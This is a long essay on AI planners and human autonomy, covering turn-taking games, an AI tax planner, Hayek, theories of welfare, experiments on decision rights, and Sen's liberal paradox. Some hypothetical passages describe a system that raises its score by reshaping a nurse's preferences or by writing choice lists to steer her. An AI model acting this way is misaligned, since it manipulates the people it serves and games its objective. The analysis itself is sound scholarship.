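Taking turns requires no money. Half the drivers use the new road today and the other half tomorrow, so everyone averages 45 minutes. A fixed rota doesn't account for who is in a hurry on a given morning, but if the town allows swaps, a nurse with an early shift can trade days with a retired neighbour. Drivers gain by cheating on their slow days, so a rota needs enforcement or some other reason for people to keep to it.

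### The price of staying independent

*The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, a 2026 preprint, suggests that AI advice could provide such a reason, but that anyone who ignores the advice would be worse off. It reports on computer tournaments of games about dividing scarce resources. In the lifeboat problem, players choose among boats and lose if theirs is overcrowded. In the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, diners choose restaurants at the same time, and chance decides who eats when several choose the same one. Some players decided for themselves, while others followed advice to take turns.

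Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) had already worked out this turn-taking strategy in *MAD Chairs*, for a repeated lifeboat game in which each boat has one seat. A player wins by picking a seat that nobody else picks. A computer records who has won at whose expense and treats each such win as a favour the winner owes. In the next round it reserves seats for the players who owe least, and those who owe most crowd into the last seat and lose. Losing reduces their debts, so over time everyone wins equally often. The opposite strategy, which Santos-Lang and Homan call caste, reserves seats for those who have won most, so the same people lose every time.

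If taking turns and keeping a caste system were the only two strategies, and players switched whenever it improved their long-run results, everyone would provably end up taking turns. The lowest-ranked player in a caste system always has something to gain by switching. But the proof only covers players who differ in nothing but their records. Real people also differ in power, and the proof doesn't apply to somebody strong enough to hold a seat by force.

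The possible gains are large. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* describes a version for human players in which five people each click one of four buttons and win a prize if nobody else clicks the same one. At most three can win. If all five click at random, about 1.6 win on average, so taking turns losing nearly doubles the number of prizes. People can't easily do this unaided, because they would have to track favours across a whole population.

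The preprint identifies four losses, which are easy to calculate in a smaller game where three people choose between two seats. Those who decide for themselves pick at random, while those who follow the AI's advice coordinate to win as often as they can. When two people follow it, they take one seat each, and the third always collides with one of them. When all three follow it, they take turns sitting out.

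| Number following the advice | Each follower wins | Each independent player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1/4 of rounds |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | – |

- **The benefit of advice** is what people miss while nobody uses it. Here, each of them wins a quarter of rounds when they could win two-thirds.
- **Collateral damage** is what independent players lose when others start following the advice. The third player's winnings fall from a quarter of rounds to none.
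- **The price of one's own autonomy** is what a person forgoes by declining the advice. It is nothing if nobody else follows it, a quarter of rounds if one other person does, and two-thirds if two do.
- **The price of others' autonomy** is what followers lose because someone stays out. They win half the time instead of two-thirds, which gives them a motive to make the advice compulsory.

In the preprint's tournaments, too, players lost more by keeping their autonomy as more of the others followed the advice, and the preprint describes this growth as exponential. Advice can become almost as hard to refuse as a command simply because other people take it. Nobody gives an order, but the last independent player in the small game loses everything by declining.

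The independent player's winnings fall to zero, though, only because the advice is meant to benefit its users alone. Suppose the two followers take both seats in a third of the rounds, and one of them sits out in the rest. Each of the three players then wins a third of the time, compared with a quarter without any advice. A benevolent system would also consider the person who ignores its advice. A company selling advice to the other two would have little reason to do so, since its customers would win less often. Part of what people seem to lose by acting independently is therefore due to an objective that leaves some people out.

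A laboratory experiment found another loss, in cooperation among people who could not use AI themselves. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, put participants from the University of Bonn's subject pool into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token put into a common pot paid 0.4 coins to every member, so the group received 1.6 coins in total and the giver got back 0.4. When nobody could use AI, people contributed 9.53 tokens on average. When they knew others in the group might be using it, they contributed 7.39, about 22% less.

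In the experiment's other game, the group's return depended on the member who put in the least effort. The researchers expected people to put in more if others could get AI advice, because the advice would help people see that everyone gains from high effort. Instead, effort fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of a possible 20. Participants also felt more distant from group members who might use AI. These were single games between strangers, so trust might recover as people got used to the technology. But the possibility of AI advice can evidently make people less cooperative before the advice has improved anything.

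### A planner that sets taxes

An AI planner can also change what decisions cost, as the toll did, and leave people to make them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten software workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses over ten tax years. Each worker learned by trial and error to gain as much money as possible for as little labour. The planner learned in the same way, adjusting the tax rate in each income bracket, and the simulation shared out the revenue equally. The planner could observe trades but not how skilled each worker was, and it couldn't tell workers what to do.

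The researchers scored the results in two ways. One was an average of the workers' welfare, weighted toward those with low incomes. The other multiplied equality by productivity, so a more equal economy could score higher while producing less. For example, an economy with an output of 80 and an equality score of 0.7 gets 56, while one with an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.5 gets 50.

The researchers compared the planner with economist Emmanuel Saez's standard tax formula. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same taxes. In one of the more complex worlds with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on the welfare average and 12% on equality multiplied by productivity, even though the workers learned to game the tax rules. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity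 in simulation. With human participants recruited online, the AI's taxes achieved about the same trade-off as the Saez formula but did better on a welfare measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these rankings depend on the welfare measure and on people doing only what the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can emigrate, retire early or work for cash. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy. *LLM Economist* (2025) has since extended the approach to simulated populations run by language models, which may behave more like people. But even a perfect simulation couldn't show whether taxpayers want to maximise equality times productivity or something else.

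Workers under this kind of planner make every decision about their own work, but whoever chose the score has made the collective decision. The planner's inability to measure skill also protects workers' freedom, because a planner that knows more about people can leave them less free even if it never gives an order. If it could measure what each person was able to earn, it could tax ability instead of income. A gifted surgeon who preferred to teach the piano would then owe a surgeon's tax, and might have to go back to operating to pay it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this outcome the slavery of the talented.

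### What people know and planners don't

The best-known economic argument against central planning also depends on the planner's ignorance. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind could have all the facts a planner needs, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by different people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle. Statistics can't convey this to a central office, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location and quality. People can use such knowledge only if they make the decision or take an active part in it.

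Prices then coordinate these separate decisions. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. The toll works similarly on a small scale. Drivers who are in a hurry pay it without having to explain themselves.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this argument in two ways. It turns know-how once kept in people's heads into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more of that data. They trace the trend back to much simpler software. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that it had taken decision-making out of the shops and that managers were there to carry out the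 plan.

Their model compares central with local ownership of a business, such as a chain of *N* similar cafés whose head office can process information about *K* of them. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by λ, and a café manager working alone could get a share α of the value that her extra effort has when she works with head office. If local knowledge can travel to head office, central ownership is sure to produce more when

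λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés, an α of 0.2 and a head office that can handle five of them, central control produces more in the model only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than about 2.5. If AI lets the head office handle all ten, that threshold falls to about 1.24. If local knowledge can't be passed to the head office, the cafés produce more when their managers run them, as Hayek would expect. The model includes only what the business produces, so a manager's loss of discretion matters in it only if she then puts in less effort.

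Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also spread decisions out, provided many people have access to it. A franchise's head office has know-how in marketing and supply chains, but a restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of decisions within a firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may continue to struggle with rare situations and unusual tastes, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

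Their reply is most convincing for facts such as stock levels and bus positions. It is less convincing for what people want, which Hayek's argument also covered when he wrote of ends whose importance only the individuals themselves know. A system can predict a nurse's wishes from her past choices. But if it then assigns her posts for five years, its records from those years don't show what she would have picked, and its evidence about her wishes goes out of date. It can ask her to rank jobs, as school matching programs ask parents to rank schools, but she can only do this well if she has had some chance to find out what the jobs are like.

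A planner has a practical reason to leave people real choices, because it has to observe those choices to stay accurate about what people want. If a system could learn people's wishes without observing their choices, this reason would disappear, and the case for letting people decide would have to rest on the value of deciding itself.

### Which gains need direction?

Some of the gains expected from an AI planner require only information. A nurse who hasn't heard about a vacancy, or a driver heading for a closed bridge, does better as soon as someone tells her, even if everyone else ignores the message.

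Congestion and pollution also need a price, because people who know the facts still have a reason to do things that harm others. A toll or tax lets people judge for themselves whether something is worth the cost. But it can leave poorer people with fewer real options, so it matters how high the charge is and who gets the revenue.

When people want the same scarce thing, a shared rule can resolve most of the conflict. Drivers can follow a rota, and deferred acceptance assigns school places using the families' own rankings. These rules are binding, but nobody has to work out what would be best for each person. Computerised turn-taking can also work this way, if people may swap turns and the system doesn't exploit those who ignore it.

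Direction is hardest to avoid when a few refusals would ruin the gain for everyone and there is no time to bargain. In the Bonn game about effort, for example, each of the four members earns 32 coins if all put in their full 20 hours. If one puts in nothing, that person keeps 20 coins and the other three get none. An evacuation below a failing dam is similar, and so is air traffic control, where one pilot who ignores instructions endangers everyone nearby. But orders in such cases cover a narrow range of actions, usually for a short time.

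When a plan assigns everyone's job, school and flat, a refusal disturbs other people, but vacancies and waiting lists can absorb many refusals. To justify taking these decisions away from residents, the city would have to show that its plan does better than giving them good information and matching them by their own rankings, not just better than the disorganized system it replaced. The estimates for the refugee placement program Annie have this limitation, because they compare it with placements by staff and not with a system that lets refugees rank towns after learning about the jobs there.

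A well-run system could therefore leave most personal choices in place and still deliver many of the gains. But it would always need an objective. Someone has to set the toll, decide whose losses count in the rota, and choose how much output to give up for equality. If residents leave these decisions to the system, they can keep every choice of road, job and school but lose their say over the rules that determine the consequences of those choices.

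## Is deciding for oneself part of welfare?

The planners considered so far optimize scores such as journey time, output, or equality multiplied by productivity. None of these scores records who made a decision, which may be a flaw in how they measure welfare. If deciding for herself is part of what makes the nurse's life go well, a system that takes the decision away and reports a gain has left out a loss to her welfare. If it isn't, the reported gain may be accurate, and the city has to choose between her welfare and her autonomy.

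The nurse's welfare from a job is *u* + *d* if she chooses it and *u* if the system chooses it for her, where *d* is the value to her of having chosen and *u* is everything else the job brings her. Suppose she would pick a job with a *u* of 7 and the system would pick one with a *u* of 8. A planner that ignores *d* would count the system's choice as a gain of 1. She actually loses 1 if *d* is 2, but she still gains 0.5 if *d* is 0.5. Counting autonomy as part of welfare therefore doesn't always protect it, because a planner can outweigh the loss of *d* by picking a sufficiently better job.

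### One nurse and four theories

Theories of welfare differ on whether *d* exists. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In their capability approach, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum consider what people are able to do and be, as well as what they end up with.

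Suppose the city's system has three vacancies for the nurse and can forecast how each would turn out.

| Post | Her enjoyment | Her own ranking | Knowledge, friendship and achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic near her home | 8 | second | 5 |
| Children's hospital | 7 | first | 6 |
| Teaching hospital | 6 | third | 9 |

A hedonist planner sends her to the clinic, a preference-satisfaction planner sends her to the children's hospital, and a planner with this objective list sends her to the teaching hospital. A capability planner offers her all three and whatever she needs to take any of them, such as childcare during night shifts.

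For a hedonist, deciding for oneself matters only through the feelings it produces. If the nurse enjoys choosing, or would resent an official letter, the forecast of her enjoyment should include that. If she would stop minding within a month, the loss is small. A hedonist planner could even show her a list written so that she is sure to pick the clinic, since to the planner, feeling that she chose is as good as choosing. The philosopher Robert Nozick's best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them.

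A planner that aims to satisfy preferences also has to find out whether the nurse cares about who decides as well as where she works. If she does, a ranking of hospitals leaves out part of what she wants. If she would rather leave the choice to the system, she loses nothing when it decides. Many objective-list accounts of welfare include autonomy, and on those accounts it counts even for a nurse who doesn't want it. But it is one good among several, so the planner can accept less of it in return for enough knowledge or friendship.

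Only the capability approach always counts a person's available options as part of their welfare. Sen compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but the person who is fasting could eat. Similarly, a nurse who picks the children's hospital from three hospitals had alternatives that a nurse assigned there did not, although they do the same job. To apply the approach, someone still has to decide which abilities matter.

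### What a welfare optimiser counts

Researchers who want machine learning to serve people better tend to start from economists' notion of welfare. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) takes as its objective a social welfare function that averages everyone's benefit *u*, with weights that let the planner favour some people over others. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that ordinary accuracy is already such a function, with equal weights for everyone and a correct prediction as the only benefit. They also insist that people have agency, meaning that people want things, know things and act on what they know.

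In this framework, agency is mostly something the planner has to anticipate. One of its examples is a school that uses a model to offer extra help to students who need to pass an exit exam. Some of the chosen students turn the help down, so places go unused and the programme achieves less. This describes the school's problem fairly, but a student who declines because she would rather spend the time on her music has made a decision about her own life, and that decision appears in the formula only if somebody includes it in her *u*.

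In *The Fable of the Beekeepers*, Lecouteux objects to this view of society. He compares the economist's planner to a beekeeper who redesigns the hive so that the bees make more honey. The planner uses incentives to steer people toward producing welfare, and judges the result from outside. Lecouteux argues that this leaves out people's ability to help shape their own preferences and to make claims on one another. He takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall the idea that each person has the authority to demand, within limits, that others let them choose. On this view, overriding the nurse fails to respect her even if it makes her better off.

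Lecouteux's argument makes autonomy important without making it part of welfare. Measuring *u* or *d* better would not answer his objection, and a planner that accepted it would have to treat some choices as limits on what it may do. The argument also lets defenders of autonomy accept that many free choices don't benefit the chooser.

### Scaltsas on prosperity without autonomy

*Reconceiving 'Wellbeing' in AI Governance*, by the philosopher Theodore Scaltsas, treats choice as a requirement for wellbeing, not just one component of it. Scaltsas starts from Aristotle, for whom wellbeing assumes *proairesis*, the agent's own choice. People choose what is good for them and then act on it. Scaltsas argues that an AI system governing a society would work out what was good for everyone together and decide for each person, leaving people without this choice and only able to carry out its decisions.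 If the system were well designed, they would still have access to health care, education, work and housing, which he calls "social prosperity". He concludes that AI governance can promise prosperity but not wellbeing. He then asks whether anything could justify trading one for the other, and whether people will get to vote on it.

Aristotle had a reason for defining wellbeing as something a planner can't supply, although a sceptic could object that this only settles the question by definition. He thought that living well consists in acting well, and that acting well involves choosing an act for the right reasons. If a machine pays someone's debt for them, that person hasn't acted honestly, even though the creditor is just as pleased. On this view, the formula *u* + *d* is wrong because it lets a large enough *u* make up for the missing choice. Multiplying the two would be closer, since the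 product is zero when a person has no choice, however good their housing is.

Aristotle also thought that people need friends, health and some money to live well, so social prosperity would give them much of what wellbeing requires. The step in which the AI decides everything is weaker than the first, because a planner could achieve many of its gains with only information, prices or shared rules. Even if the system assigns a nurse to a ward, she still decides how patiently to treat a frightened child and whether to admit a mistake. Aristotle's virtues concern conduct like this at least as much as the choice of a career. She would lose nearly all of these decisions only if the system also directed her work minute by minute, as some warehouse software does.

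In a separate talk, Scaltsas argues that regulation could make matters worse. He predicts that people will trust AI because it is regulated, and will gradually hand over their decisions until they live under a "benevolent autocracy". He offers no measurements to support this forecast, but it describes how people could give up their autonomy without ever voting to do so.

### Choosing as exercise

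John Stuart Mill gave a different reason for thinking that choice belongs to a good life. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people use their judgement, observation and even moral sense only when they choose, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow stronger with use. People who let others plan their lives need only the ability to imitate. Mill admitted that someone might be guided along a good path without these faculties. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, grew corn and tried lawsuits, and thought it would be a great loss to replace people with them.

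Part of this argument is about results, and a planner could in principle include it in its calculations. Suppose the system's choices for the nurse are worth 8 a year. Her own are worth 6 in the first year and improve by half a point a year until they reach 9. She chooses better than the system from the sixth year, and by the end of the eleventh the total value of her choices exceeds what the system's would have been. A planner that looks only one year ahead takes over her decisions at the start, because 8 is more than 6, and she never gets the practice she needs to improve.

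If the planner's choices are worth 9.5 instead, the nurse never catches up, and an AI system may also improve faster than she does. Mill then has to rely on his other claim, that a person with developed judgement has a better life even if someone else could have got her a better job. Some lost skills also matter less than others. Few people feel diminished because a calculator does their long division, and the nurse could use her judgement about friends, politics and the care of her patients.

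In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez apply a similar concern to particular fields of work, using cases from medicine, finance and education. They distinguish people's competence to make informed judgements in their field from their ability to form their own values within it, and AI advice can affect either. A doctor might still be able to read a scan, for example, but absorb the system's standard for how much risk a patient should accept instead of forming her own.

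Other philosophers think freedom is valuable only for what it brings. Will Kymlicka argued that if choosing were good in itself, more of it should make life better, yet someone who has chosen a spouse twenty times has not lived better than someone who chose once and never had reason to reconsider. He thinks people value the marriage, the work or the cause itself, and need freedom to find and pursue it. Sarah Conly is more interventionist. Lecouteux reports that she thinks autonomy "has been overvalued" because people's own choices often harm them by their own standards.

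Kymlicka's example counts against the idea that each extra act of choosing adds value. It counts less against the idea that people benefit from having the right to decide, since the person who married once could have refused and can still leave. Conly's argument depends on how often people err and how well the alternative performs, so it becomes stronger as AI systems improve. Such improvements do not affect the arguments from Aristotle and Darwall.

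### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure *d* by finding out what people will give up to make a decision themselves. But people usually have a practical reason to keep control, because they expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would. Economists have to design an experiment that removes this reason before they can attribute any remaining willingness to give something up to the value of the decision right itself.

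Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured in two stages whether people value control for its own sake. Participants worked in pairs, and one of them, the principal, had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost more. The principal could hand this right to the partner, and stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make for that to be worthwhile. At that minimum, the principal was treating two gambles as equally good, one with control and one without. Later, the principals priced the same two gambles with no project or partner. On average, they valued the gamble that had come without control about 17% more highly, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

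*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested whether people in France and Japan value control because they desire power, independence from others, or self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive that made a significant difference.

The most direct measurement of how much people value deciding for themselves is in *Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp (June 2026). They gave 1,422 people online ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting one prize until each person liked both about equally. Then they asked how much each person would pay to pick between those two lotteries personally instead of having someone else pick. Because the person valued both equally, choosing brought no practical benefit.

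On average, people paid 5% of the lottery's expected value to choose. But the average hides a sharp division:

| Attitude | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Paid nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Careless answers do not seem to explain the result. Among the 49% of participants whose choices were highly consistent, the average payment was 5.6%. This is well below the figure from Bartling and colleagues. Freundt and colleagues attribute the difference to their experiment isolating a single motive. In the earlier experiment, the decision right also gave the principal influence over another person's earnings.

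Freundt and colleagues also let 195 other participants hand the choice to a coin toss. The average payment to keep the decision fell from 67 points to 33, and among the most consistent participants it was no longer clearly above zero. So about half of the original payment seems to have been for preventing another person from choosing. This fits poorly with the French and Japanese result, in which independence from others didn't matter, though that experiment tested control over a project rather than a simple choice between lotteries.

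A planner who took the decision away from everyone would harm a majority but please the 27% who paid to avoid choosing. A system that let each person say whether they wanted to choose could suit both groups. However, findings about lotteries may not apply to other decisions. People who will pay not to pick between two gambles might still be appalled if someone else picked their job.

### Handing decisions to AI

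An AI system resembles the coin in that no other person appears to be choosing, and laboratory evidence suggests that this makes a difference. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate decisions to an AI agent and to a human agent. They used both agents too little, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

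Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people's apparent aversion to algorithms may largely be a wish to make the decision themselves, whoever would otherwise make it. Overconfidence could produce the same pattern, because people who hear that an agent outperforms participants in general may think they are the exception. The comparison does count against the idea that people dislike delegating to AI in particular. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the same preference even for moral decisions with real consequences. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people delegated these decisions to AI more often than to another human.

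People want less guidance from AI than from human experts when the decision concerns their own health or money. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public about four ways of designing advice, some of which prioritized the best outcome and others the user's agency. Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred to get only information from an AI adviser, but information and a recommendation from a human expert.

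These results are compatible. In the delegation experiments, people handed a limited task to an agent they knew did it well, and they could have kept the task. An adviser who recommends an operation is trying to influence what the patient wants. People may accept that from a doctor because they can ask her why, or because they think she understands what is at stake for them. Schaap asked people to choose between systems that offered different mixes of control and benefits, and also found that the trade-off depended on the context. A planner that assigned jobs, school places and medical treatment could not use a single value of *d* for all three.

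The coin and the AI agent also have no visible operator, unlike a city's planner. If people dislike being subject to someone else's choice, they may mind an AI system more once they know that officials or a company wrote its objective.

### Does a vote make people happier?

Joint self-rule might also contribute to welfare. Switzerland offers a test because its 26 cantons share a national government but differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored each canton's rights of direct democracy from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents in 1992.

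After allowing for income, age, employment and other differences, they found that each extra point on the democracy index was associated with a 2.8 percentage point increase in the share of people completely satisfied with their lives, about the same as the difference between the lowest income group and the next one up. The gap between Geneva, with the weakest rights, and the canton of Basel-Landschaft, with the strongest, was 11 percentage points. For comparison, being unemployed lowered the share by 21 percentage points.

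Direct democracy could make people happier because it produces better laws or because they like having a say. Frey and Stutzer separated these effects by comparing Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same laws but cannot vote on them. An extra point on the index of direct democracy went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points among citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. They concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit came from the right to take part, which they call procedural utility.

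The comparison is clever, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. When Frey and Stutzer directly tested the gap between citizens and foreigners, it was not statistically significant even at the weakest level they used. Foreigners also differ from citizens in ways that could affect how much they gain from local politics, such as their language and how long they expect to stay.

Later researchers doubted the main result as well. The cantons with stronger direct democracy are mostly German-speaking, and *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction in newer data after accounting for language. Frey and Stutzer had made a similar adjustment and still found the link in their data. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011)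 used a 2006 survey and a statistical method better suited to people grouped within cantons. It found that direct democracy had no substantive effect on happiness, and that satisfaction with democracy had little connection to satisfaction with life.

They did find some evidence that people are more satisfied with democracy where citizens use their rights. Formal rights are a poor guide to how much people use them. Geneva, which came last on Frey and Stutzer's index, was among the cantons with the most popular initiatives between 1990 and 2005. The argument that having a vote makes people happier is therefore weak, at least when comparing some direct democracy with more. These findings don't show how people would feel if they lost their say altogether, since even Geneva's voters elected their government.

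The case for joint self-rule might not depend on happiness. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an AI ruler that makes better and fairer policy than any parliament. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to such a ruler as a moral duty. On another view, citizens would be alienated from a society whose laws did not come from their own agency, however good the laws were. Lechterman takes this view seriously but adds that many people might accept the alienation in return for much less injustice.

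### Would people let AI govern?

Some surveys suggest that many people would let AI replace politicians in at least some decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. In a survey two years later by IE University in Spain, which Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China.

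More recent American results depend heavily on the question asked. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers a poll of 1,496 likely voters under 40, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. Pollsters asked whether they supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. 41% supported the proposal, including 21% who strongly supported it, and 49% opposed it, including 35% who strongly opposed it. The Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, was a partner in the poll.

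Enthusiasm is much lower when pollsters ask about trust and control. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults that spring and found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it little or not at all. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

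Many people also want a human involved in particular decisions. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% would allow AI to assist with hiring but not make the final call, and 26% would allow it to assist with parole. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most people would want a human to help read their medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Wanting the best result does not easily explain this preference, though some respondents may not have believed that AI could be more accurate.

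A person can, without contradiction, want AI to replace politicians and want humans to stay in control. Most voters don't write laws now, so replacing a legislator with an AI system takes decisions away from someone else, often someone they distrust. The surveys rarely measure whether people would give up the power to remove the system afterwards, which is the part of joint self-rule they themselves would lose.

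### From wanting a choice to benefiting from it

Suppose a planner had perfect data on what everyone would pay to make each decision. On a preference-satisfaction theory, the planner would have measured *d*, at least if people understood what they were choosing. The other theories would require more evidence. A hedonist, for example, would need to know whether those who chose felt better afterwards. People's willingness to pay for something doesn't prove that it improves their lives, as smokers' spending on cigarettes shows.

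The disagreement is clearest over the participants who paid not to choose. A preference theorist would say they are better off when someone else decides. If autonomy is on the objective list, they lose something good and are mistaken to pay to lose it. An experiment can show how many such people there are, but not which view of them is right.

Even on a preference theory, the amount people pay to keep a decision can be a misleading measure of its value to them. Freundt and colleagues note that they measured what people wanted after offering them the chance to delegate, and the offer itself may change how people feel. Someone who would have been content if another person had quietly picked a lottery may feel passive or incompetent when giving the decision up. The researchers also suggest that choice, like other goods, may be worth less to people who already have plenty of it. Their participants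 made hundreds of decisions of their own that week. A resident whom the system had already assigned a job, a flat and a school might pay far more than 5% to keep the next decision, and a planner that relied on today's figures would then underestimate the loss.

In the same experiment, how much people paid to choose was almost unrelated to their answers to standard psychological questions about autonomy and control, or to the World Values Survey question about how free people feel. This is a reason not to replace payments with a questionnaire. Even in a city whose residents report feeling free, many might pay to get a decision back.

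### When the system shapes what people want

All these measures assume that people's wishes exist independently of the system that is trying to satisfy them. Suppose the city scores the nurse's satisfaction as 10 minus the gap between the number of emergency shifts she wants each month and the number she gets:

score = 10 − |shifts wanted − shifts given|

She wants eight shifts and gets three, so her score is 5. The system can raise it to 10 by giving her eight, or by leaving her with three and showing her so many stories about exhausted emergency nurses over a couple of years that she wants only three. The second result still scores only 5 by her original wishes, but the eight shifts she once asked for would also score 5 by her new ones.

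The city can't solve this by always going back to her original wishes, because people also change their minds for good reasons. She might have worked a few night shifts and discovered that she couldn't sleep. The difference lies in how the change happened, which the score doesn't record. Lecouteux thinks people take an active part in forming their preferences. If so, an adequate account of how they are doing would have to include that history. The problem can also arise without anyone intending it. A system that keeps whatever raises the score can drift towards changing people's wishes because that is easier than finding more shifts.

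A system can influence people just by telling them what it expects. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. An AI tool trained on earlier games predicted what each person would give. People who saw their prediction before deciding gave less than a group with no predictions. The drop was largest when a human overseer had deliberately withheld the prediction, so people were evidently not just copying a number, and withholding it didn't restore the choice they would otherwise have made.

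Such effects weaken every measure, though not equally. Reports of happiness and rankings of jobs are the most vulnerable because the system may have changed the feelings and preferences they measure. After years of assigned jobs, people might pay less to make the choice themselves because they have stopped caring about it, or more because their desire for it has grown. Approval of AI government could rise because the government was good or because nobody remembered another kind.

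Objective lists and capabilities are more reliable measures, because the city can establish which posts a nurse could take, and what she would lose by refusing one, without asking how she feels. But somebody has to decide which goods and abilities to count. Residents' judgement may also reflect what the system has taught them to value, while leaving the choice to experts takes another decision away from residents.

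Mill proposed comparing pleasures by asking people who have experienced both, and a similar test could help here. A city could record residents' wishes before the system starts, introduce it in some districts before others, and let people move between them. Those who had lived under both arrangements could then say which they preferred and whether they would pay to switch. They wouldn't be neutral judges, because both arrangements would have shaped them, but their views wouldn't have been formed under only one. The test becomes impossible once every district has joined and a generation has grown up with its jobs and homes assigned.

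## Can a planner respect personal choices and still maximise welfare?

A city might hope to have both welfare and autonomy by letting each resident settle certain personal matters and having an AI system maximise welfare in everything else. Amartya Sen identified a logical problem with such a plan in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He proved that giving each of two people even one small right can conflict with the modest welfare requirement that society prefer whatever everyone prefers.

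### One book and two readers

Sen considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and produce a ranking for society. He set three conditions. The first, unrestricted domain, is that the rule works whatever rankings people have. The second, the weak Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher. The third, minimal liberalism, is that at least two people each have a decision right over at least one pair of outcomes, meaning that society ranks that pair as the person does, whatever everybody else thinks. Sen had in mind matters such as the colour of a person's walls or whether they sleep on their back or belly.

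Society's ranking must also give at least one best outcome in any list of options. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist, 2009) explains that this is less than Kenneth Arrow required in his earlier impossibility theorem, so Sen's result doesn't come from asking for too much consistency.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (*a*), Lewd reads it (*b*), or nobody does (*c*). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it herself than let Lewd enjoy it, so she ranks the outcomes *c*, *a*, *b*. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more, so he ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. The proof takes three steps:

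1. Prude has the right to decide between reading the book and leaving it unread. She prefers to leave it, so society ranks *c* above *a*.
2. Lewd has the same right over his own reading. He prefers to read, so society ranks *b* above *c*.
3. Both of them prefer *a* to *b*, so society ranks *a* above *b*.

Society now ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Whichever outcome it picks, its own ranking puts another one higher.

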